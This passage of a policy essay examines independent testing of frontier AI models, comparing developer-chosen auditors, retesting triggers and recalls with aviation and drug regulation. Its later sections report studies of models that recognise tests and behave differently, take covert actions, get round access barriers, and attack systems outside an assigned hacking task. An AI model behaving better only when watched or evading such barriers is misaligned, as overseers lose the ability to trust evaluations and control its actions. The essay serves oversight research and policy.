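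Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is unfortunate that Anthropic kept a right of approval over this review, because the finding on biological weapons is one of those where an outsider's verdict matters most. There may still be good practical reasons to start a new evaluator on a small task, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

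### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", and critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, calling the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

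OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

An assessor with a specific question may learn more from the right checkpoint than from a million Slack messages, but this works only for questions somebody has already thought to ask. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots", and a list of approved employees is likely to reflect the blind spots of the company that wrote it. Managers would also know from the list who might have talked, which matters more after the dismissals.

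Under a less familiar rule that may prove just as important, Apollo can't publish what it learns informally from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means an employee's warning might appear in the report only as an unexplained gap.

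Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI has gone well beyond what most developers allowed a year earlier, but the testers still have less access than an employee would.

### Who pays, and what else testers need

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, either directly or with free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but the factories in Gujarat could put pressure on their auditors without offering bonuses for good results, because they could hire someone else the following year.

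Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that the prospect of future business influences ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted access to models and computing credits from developers. It can afford to refuse payment; in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But even a well-funded evaluator can get an unreleased model only from its developer, so losing access may be a more serious threat to AI testers than losing a fee.

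Business ties can be harder to see than fees. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use AI. Its experience of how businesses use these models could make it a better tester, but its stake in the partnership gives it a reason not to embarrass Anthropic. Whether it meets the Forum's first condition depends on what counts as "other significant commercial business".

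Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to consulting than to auditing, so its work should not count as a fourth independent verdict.

### Who should audit the auditors

A developer's promise to choose auditors well is a weak safeguard, so several proposals would give an outside body some control over who may audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, decisions and internal use of AI, as well as particular models.

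The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which roughly matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. If each report stated its level, readers could tell a four-day test from a four-month investigation when both are described as "independently audited".

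To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The US body decides who may do the work, investigates failures and sets fines.

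Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and could gain from a rule requiring more audits. Even so, the proposal sensibly warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Developers could pay into a common pool according to their spending on computing, and the overseeing body could assign auditors from an approved list. It could choose at random, but only among auditors with the right skills, because an expert on biology can't audit cybersecurity. Only a handful of organisations are competent, so the body might be choosing between two.

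California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report misconduct. Registration makes it easier to remove a bad auditor, but Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, and many of them still filed false reports. Another California bill, Senate Bill 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm the model caused. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek a certificate, and to seek it from the least demanding certifier. Such a scheme would need someone to retest a sample of certified models and withdraw approval from certifiers that had missed serious problems.

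### A checklist, applied to Apollo's work at OpenAI

The following questions draw on the Gujarat experiment and the Forum's conditions, and should apply to most agreements between a developer and an outside tester. The answers are for Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

- **Did someone other than the developer choose the tester?** No. OpenAI chose all four assessors.
- **Is the tester's income safe if it reports bad news?** Partly. OpenAI says payment never depends on results, but the work lasts four months and OpenAI can choose someone else next time.
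- **Did the tester help set the questions?** Probably. Apollo Research published a post in October on four claims that developers need to establish about scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), and its assessment at OpenAI covers four claims on the same subject.
- **Can the tester see what the developer's own experts see?** Partly. It gets unreleased models and training data, but only a selection, and it can't read internal messages.
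- **Can it speak to any employee in private?** No. OpenAI approves the list and has to be included before anyone else has a substantive conversation with Apollo.
- **Can it publish an unfavourable finding?** Yes. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding looks bad.
- **Will readers know what is missing?** Mostly. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
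- **Will anyone check the tester's work?** Not systematically. METR's assessment may overlap with Apollo's, but the four organisations mainly have different tasks.

Given these answers, a reader should give more weight to bad news from Apollo than to good news. Apollo depends on OpenAI for access, so it has a reason not to report that a model tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, and if it does report this, OpenAI will have had every chance to correct the facts. A report that Apollo found nothing is weaker evidence, because OpenAI selected the models, the data and the people. Letting METR repeat a random fifth of Apollo's tests, without telling Apollo in advance which ones, would make a good result easier to believe, and both teams will already be working with OpenAI.

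## Retesting a product that changes and acting on harm after release

An outside tester's verdict applies only to the version it tested, and developers often change a model soon after release. The verdict would soon be worthless without any retesting, but it would be impossible to retest everything after every change. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and medical devices therefore sort changes by how much harm they could do. They also monitor a product after approval, because some dangers appear only once many people use it.

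### Small and large changes to an aircraft

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* classifies design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major. The FAA can let a company approve minor changes by an agreed method before the company submits any data. For a major change, the company must give the FAA its evidence and show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules.

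A company changing an old design must normally meet the rules in force when it applies to make the change. It may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or if a newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to apply for a new certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design.

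The FAA also has to consider earlier changes together with the new one. It adopted this approach in 2000 because small changes had added up to significant differences from the original products, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). If the agency compared each version only with the previous one, a company could gradually produce a very different aircraft through a series of small changes.

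"Significant" has proved hard to define. After the crashes of the 737 MAX, a changed version of a 1967 design, Congress told the FAA to write objective criteria and to begin making new rules by the end of 2022. Elias reports that Congress also wanted the agency to consider a time limit after which a company could no longer amend an old certificate. In July 2026 the FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still proposing definitions in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). A working group of international authorities had warned that one of the committee's earlier definitions could lead to fewer findings of significant change, and the committee simplified it. An AI rule that used the word "significant" would probably lead to the same argument over its definition.

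### Three classes of drug change

Drug companies also change approved products, for example by moving production to a new factory or rewording a label. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts manufacturing changes by their potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that could affect its safety or effectiveness.

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
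|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get the FDA's approval before selling the changed drug | A new mix of inactive ingredients |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and usually wait 30 days | A new container that doesn't affect quality |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that only adds colour |

During the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that information is missing or that the change needs approval after all. If the agency doesn't respond, the company can start selling the changed drug, but the FDA can order the company to stop if it later disapproves the change. Even for a minimal change, the company has to assess the effects and include the data in its annual report.

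Drug labeling rules make it easier to add caution than to reduce it. A company can usually strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its notice, but most other label changes need approval first. This makes sense because patients can be injured while a warning is delayed. An AI developer should have the same freedom to tighten its safeguards and thresholds.

A company can also submit a protocol to the FDA in advance, setting out the tests and pass marks for a particular type of manufacturing change. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may need less review.

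### Approving updates to medical AI in advance

The FDA has developed this idea furthest for medical devices that use AI, whose makers often want to retrain them on new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the original device. The maker can then introduce those changes without applying again if they pass the plan's tests.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) was the first final guidance on plans for AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the latest revision, which the agency issued on August 18, 2025. The FDA's 2025 edition still recommends a plan with three parts:

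- a description of each change, which in the 2024 text includes the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether software will make them automatically
- the method for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect

Under the 2024 text, the maker must keep its test data separate from its training data, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and drop the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable because equipment can break, but an inspector should look closely at how often a maker uses it.

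The maker also has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allowed each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the previous version. A device that started at 95% accuracy could fall to 85% after ten updates, even though every update passed. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would keep accuracy at 94% or higher.

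If the maker makes a significant change outside the plan, or doesn't follow the plan's method, it will probably need to file a new application. A device that departs from its plan can also become illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it.

#### A device that coaches ultrasound users

In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a good picture of the heart. In one of the studies supporting the application, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan patients, and cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough.

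The authorisation included a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA later singled out as notable. The agency's rule for this type of device requires the maker to describe how large a change must be to risk significantly affecting safety or effectiveness. The maker must also state how it will test smaller changes and what counts as a pass.

The FDA has since authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) through all three of its main routes for approving devices, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on these plans for medical devices generally. An international forum of device regulators finalised its own principles in August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

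#### Where advance approval stops working

A plan can cover only changes that the maker has foreseen, and the FDA recommends including a small number of specific ones. The device must also keep its intended use. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software helps doctors examine skin lesions. The maker could use its plan to make the software available on new smartphones if their cameras met a stated standard. It could not offer the software directly to patients, because they would face risks that the plan did not address.

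The maker tests each update and decides whether it passed. The FDA sees the results only if it inspects the company's records or asks for them, and it doesn't intend to review those updates again when the maker next applies. This brings back much of the maker's conflict of interest, although the maker can't change the pass marks. The examples in the guidance are all hypothetical, so they don't show how often makers keep to their plans.

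In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The company must apply again before it advertises this ability. The method would need changing for general-purpose AI, because some of a chatbot's millions of users will find a new ability whether or not the developer advertises it. A plan for an AI model therefore has to set limits on what the model can do, as well as on what the developer claims for it.

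### Reports and orders after approval

Testing before approval will miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure.

#### What the FAA did between the two MAX crashes

Elias explains that airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects to the FAA, which keeps the reports in a central database and looks for trends. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every operator of that type of aircraft to inspect, repair or replace something. If the aircraft needs a design change, the manufacturer must submit one to the FAA and, after approval, make it available to all operators.

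The FAA reacted quickly to the first MAX crash, in October 2018. Nine days later it issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to handle a faulty sensor. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came in March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

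The FAA had identified and quantified the danger. Its temporary remedy failed because it relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly, which the first crash had put in doubt. After an accident, a regulator should not accept a remedy that depends on the same assumption unless someone has retested that assumption.

#### Side effects that look like ordinary illness

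A drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Doctors and patients can report too, but most don't have to, so the FDA never learns of many cases. Reports are best at revealing unusual injuries and much worse at revealing that a drug makes a common illness more common.

The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, though many of its older users might have had one anyway. In 2000 a trial by its maker, Merck, found at least four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain its results, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then it had been on the market for more than five years and about 20 million Americans had taken it.

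AI developers face a similar difficulty in detecting harm after release. They may notice when a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, but they can't tell from any single conversation whether a model is making lonely users slightly lonelier. To find out, they would need to compare those users with people who don't use the model.

#### Follow-up studies that arrive late

The FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. The company has a reason to test quickly before approval, because it loses sales with each month of delay. Once the drug is approved, a slow trial lets the company keep selling a drug that may not help patients.

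In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated drug approvals still lacked a completed confirmatory trial. The planned completion date had passed for 35 of them. Some trials are late through no fault of the developer, because patients have little reason to enroll and risk getting a placebo when they can already buy the drug.

The FDA took about four years to withdraw its approval of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, after the confirmatory trial failed. The agency had approved the drug in 2011. The trial failed in 2019, the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company contested the proposal. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. By then, Congress had allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and had shortened the withdrawal procedure.

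An AI developer that releases a model and promises to finish a safety test later would have the same reason to delay. The promise should therefore include a deadline and a consequence that takes effect automatically if the developer misses it, such as switching off the feature concerned.

### What should trigger a new test of an AI model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong or distressed. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

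This was an ordinary update to an existing model, with no new name and no large gain in ability, so a rule that required tests only for new models would not have covered it.

Developers have set different triggers for retesting their models. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for a full assessment when a model had four times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods), or after six months of improvements from further training. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models, unexpectedly large gains from smaller updates, and changes in how the company offers a model that make its earlier safety reports no longer apply. Anthropic's trigger was easier to check, but it would not have required a new assessment when a model gained a new tool or a safeguard was weakened. OpenAI's covers more, but the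 company itself has to judge when a report no longer applies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach to OpenAI's. A developer must update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new kinds of use, and serious incidents. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

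These are sensible triggers, and the duty to finish before release is the most valuable part. But the developer still decides whether a change is large enough, and it would rather not delay an update. A fixed list would leave less room for argument:

| Change | How it can add danger | Least that the developer should retest |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model may gain abilities or lose good habits | A short set of tests for every dangerous ability and safeguard |
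| New tools, or more computing power per answer | The model can act on knowledge it already had | Whole tasks, with the new tools or computing power |
| Weaker safeguards | More dangerous requests get an answer | Attempts to get round the safeguards that remain |
| Wider access | More people can misuse it, including some the developer knows nothing about | The safeguards, with the new kinds of user in mind |

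The third and fourth changes may leave the model file as it was, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal them and the developer would have to report them.

A full retest after every small update would be wasteful. A developer could instead adapt the FDA's plan for medical devices and file it with an outside body before release. The plan might describe monthly training to reduce needless refusals, with a short set of tests after each round. To pass, the model would have to refuse dangerous requests almost as often as the original release did and score below a set limit on each dangerous ability. If it failed either requirement, the developer would withhold the update until an outsider had examined it. An outsider should also repeat the tests on a few randomly chosen updates.

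### Fitting a review between two models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, followed 60 days later, on September 22, according to Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Suppose an outside review of Opus 5 had begun on July 24 and Anthropic had waited for the result. A 30-day review, the length in a bill that a later section discusses, would have ended on August 23, halfway to the day Opus 5.5 was ready. A 60-day review would have ended on that day. If Opus 5.5 then needed its own 60-day review, it would have come out on November 21, and at that pace the public would always be one model behind.

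Each model would arrive 60 days late, but the delay would not keep growing, because the models would still arrive 60 days apart. The delay would grow if a review took longer than the interval between models and there were only one team of reviewers. With 90-day reviews, the team would still be busy with Opus 5 when Opus 5.5 was ready, and each new model would be delayed 30 days longer than the last. A second team would solve this, if enough qualified people exist.

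Reviewers can also start earlier. If they begin 20 days before the model is finished, using a late checkpoint, a 30-day review delays the release by only 10 days. They would have to spend some of those 10 days checking what changed between the checkpoint and the final version. They can also build on their review of the previous model and concentrate on the differences, as long as they sometimes compare the new model with a much older one.

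On these assumptions, thirty days seems workable for a major model, but it would be far too long for the small updates in between. That is the best argument for approving small updates in advance.

### Switching a model off, and copies nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than an airline can ground a fleet. It can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or remove only the dangerous tool. The FDA asks makers of AI devices whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version, and AI developers should write their own criteria before release. They also need to keep the old version ready to run and know that it doesn't have the same fault.

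Withdrawing a model still disrupts the people who use it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. A hospital or bank that has built its software around one model could suffer more serious harm. Developers will be slower to withdraw a model the more people depend on it, so they should set the criteria for withdrawal before many people depend on it.

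None of this works for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the model file, are openly available. The developer can take down its own copy, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, and any of them can upload the file again. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had leaked the weights, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests.

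Aircraft and drugs are easier to recall than downloadable AI models because regulators have someone to contact. The FAA keeps a register of American aircraft and their owners. A drug company knows which wholesalers it supplied, and any pills missed by a recall eventually expire. A model file doesn't wear out, and nobody has a list of who holds copies. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies, so it may never receive the reports that would justify a recall. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous version have no reason to switch.

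Open release lets outside researchers test the model without the developer's permission, among other benefits. But it leaves the developer no remedy except a warning, so the developer has to get the decision right beforehand. When testing the model, it should assume that users will remove the safeguards and train the model further. It could also offer the model through its own service for several months, while it can still switch the model off, and then publish the weights only if no serious danger has appeared.

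## Testing a general-purpose product that may recognise the test

A registered test plan and an honest outside checker are useful only if a good test shows how the product will behave in use. Tests of an airliner or a pill mostly do, because the regulator knows exactly what the product is and what it is for, people broadly agree on which harms to measure, and the product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. None of these conditions is fully true of a general-purpose AI model.

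### Whether approval rules suit AI models

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether approval power like the FDA's would work for the most advanced AI models. They argue that it works for drugs because of several often overlooked conditions, few of which AI meets.

The regulator has to be able to identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients all concerns the same product. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and it is unclear when it becomes a new product. A fixed list of changes that require a retest would solve much of this problem, but not for models that people can download and alter themselves.

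A regulator also has to know which companies to oversee. The leading AI developers are well known, but cheaper training could bring in many small ones. Businesses that build products on someone else's model may also change its safeguards without knowing enough about the model to test the result. Carpenter and Ezell's own partial answer is that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could probably detect it. This helps less when the laboratory is in a country that doesn't cooperate.

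Drug companies would find it hard to run a secret trial or sell a secret drug, because hospitals, insurers and doctors are involved, but AI developers can do much of their testing unobserved. Inspectors could examine the developers' logs, but this would take many staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Drug regulators have gaps in enforcement too, as the late follow-up studies show.

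A regulator that acts only at release would also be too late to prevent someone from stealing an unreleased model and using it. This is less of a concern with drugs, because a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt the public.

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles: enforcing the rules, and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk. FDA reviewers know to look for liver damage and how to estimate its frequency from a large trial. But nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms an AI model might cause, and there may be others nobody has imagined. The stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

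Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA took decades to develop the tests and institutions it now relies on. Lighter rules, such as a duty to report test results, could help AI regulators learn in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning gradually is dangerous if the first serious mistake is hard to recover from.

### Uses that nobody listed

American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not assessed. This is called off-label prescribing, and it makes up an estimated one-fifth or so of prescriptions. Drug approval has long operated alongside such uses, so an AI model's wide range of uses is not enough reason to give up on approval.

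Off-label prescribing works as well as it does because a trained doctor decides whether each patient should get the drug. The doctor knows the patient's history and can be sued or lose their licence. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation relies on this profession and on liability law, and that AI has only early versions of both. Doctors still make mistakes. In the 1990s many prescribed fenfluramine and phentermine together for weight loss, although the FDA had approved the drugs only separately. Fenfluramine left the market in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves.

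AI developers have begun building something like a prescription system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. This limits the riskiest uses to a smaller group, although vetting a customer once is a weaker check than having a doctor decide on each prescription.

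Testers can also look for a few severe harms, whatever the user is trying to do, without having to cover every use. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Testing for severe harms is a good way to deal with the breadth of a general-purpose product's uses, but it covers only harms that someone has thought to list, often after an incident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI developed a test of whether models attack computers outside their assigned task. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Aviation's rules also grew out of accidents, but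 the damage from any one crash was limited.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, the text it generates before answering. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that Apollo Research first saw this happen spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

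In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study that included an experimental OpenAI model. The model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 2% of cases at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one. The training between these checkpoints was meant to make the model more capable, not to teach it to recognise tests.

The researchers also checked whether this awareness affected how often models took covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed mentions of a test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such mentions. Some of the models' good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising the tests.

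A large improvement in test results is harder to interpret when the model may recognise the test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training against covert actions cut their rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. On a set of conversations that resembled real use, the same kind of training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two differently, so they are not directly comparable. But the training also made the model more aware of being evaluated, which may explain part of the fall to 0.4%.

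#### Measurements from 2026

By 2026, awareness rates were higher in several tests. In May, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo Research had yet observed, according to its *Scheming research*. The table gives later figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported by the blogger cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

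| Model | What testers counted | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning that showed awareness, in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning that showed awareness, in Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7%, compared with Astra's 41.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Signs inside the model that awareness had shaped a choice, in Anthropic's automated audits | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35% |

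These rows can't be compared with each other because Apollo's scenarios differ from ordinary coding work, and Anthropic counts only awareness that appears to have influenced the model's actions.

Even the ranking of models on a single measure may be unreliable. To measure how well a model tells tests from real use, researchers need transcripts of both. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the choice of AI model used to produce the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in results and could change the ranking. Questions that revealed awareness of being tested well in one model sometimes did little better than chance in another. A regulator should therefore hesitate to set a legal limit such as "no more than 10% awareness".

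### How developers adjust their results

OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble real work. For Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next step. Another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking.

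OpenAI then left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning had shown awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. OpenAI also had a model guess which of two transcripts was the original and which was the simulation. It picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

These checks make it less likely that awareness of being tested explains Astra's advantage, but they can't rule it out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to whether it recognised a test.

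Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, it suppressed internal patterns associated with this recognition and repeated its audits. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, according to a system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This result is more useful than a rate of test awareness alone because it shows the direction and rough size of the effect. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no such estimate, so readers know that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts but not whether it made the model look better or worse.

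Apollo had three days to test Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. It concluded that these rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because the time was short and the model often recognised the tests. A developer should not count such a report as a pass.

### When recognising a test makes a model look worse

Some results fit the expectation that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task measured behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task.

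In ten other models, the rate of following a rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the researchers told the model that its answers might be monitored. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the size of the difference depended on the model and on the value it had to set aside to follow the rule.

OpenAI found the opposite in a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on November 3, 2026. They used the Respecting Warnings test, in which a model meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and should not try to get round it. They compared the results with how the models behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in the real work,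 by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test attempts, but their behaviour depended more on what they thought was being tested. They respected the barrier 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test's purpose in their reasoning, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. This makes some sense, since a model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it.

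Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests and the real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But their results mean a developer can't correct for test awareness by assuming models always behave worse in real use. On the same test, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Both figures may overstate the problem in real use.

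A test by UK AISI shows why a developer shouldn't dismiss a bad result just because the model knew the situation was fake. In a simulated hacking challenge, Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that everything was simulated. The result would be less worrying if the model attacked only when it was right about that, but UK AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted.

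### What Volkswagen's software did

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. The cars passed the standardised, repeatable laboratory test for years, but in ordinary driving some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, only after American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the readings.

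The closest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. In December 2026, OpenAI described an approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for failures. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and do not show how common a problem is in real use. Records of real use are therefore needed as well.

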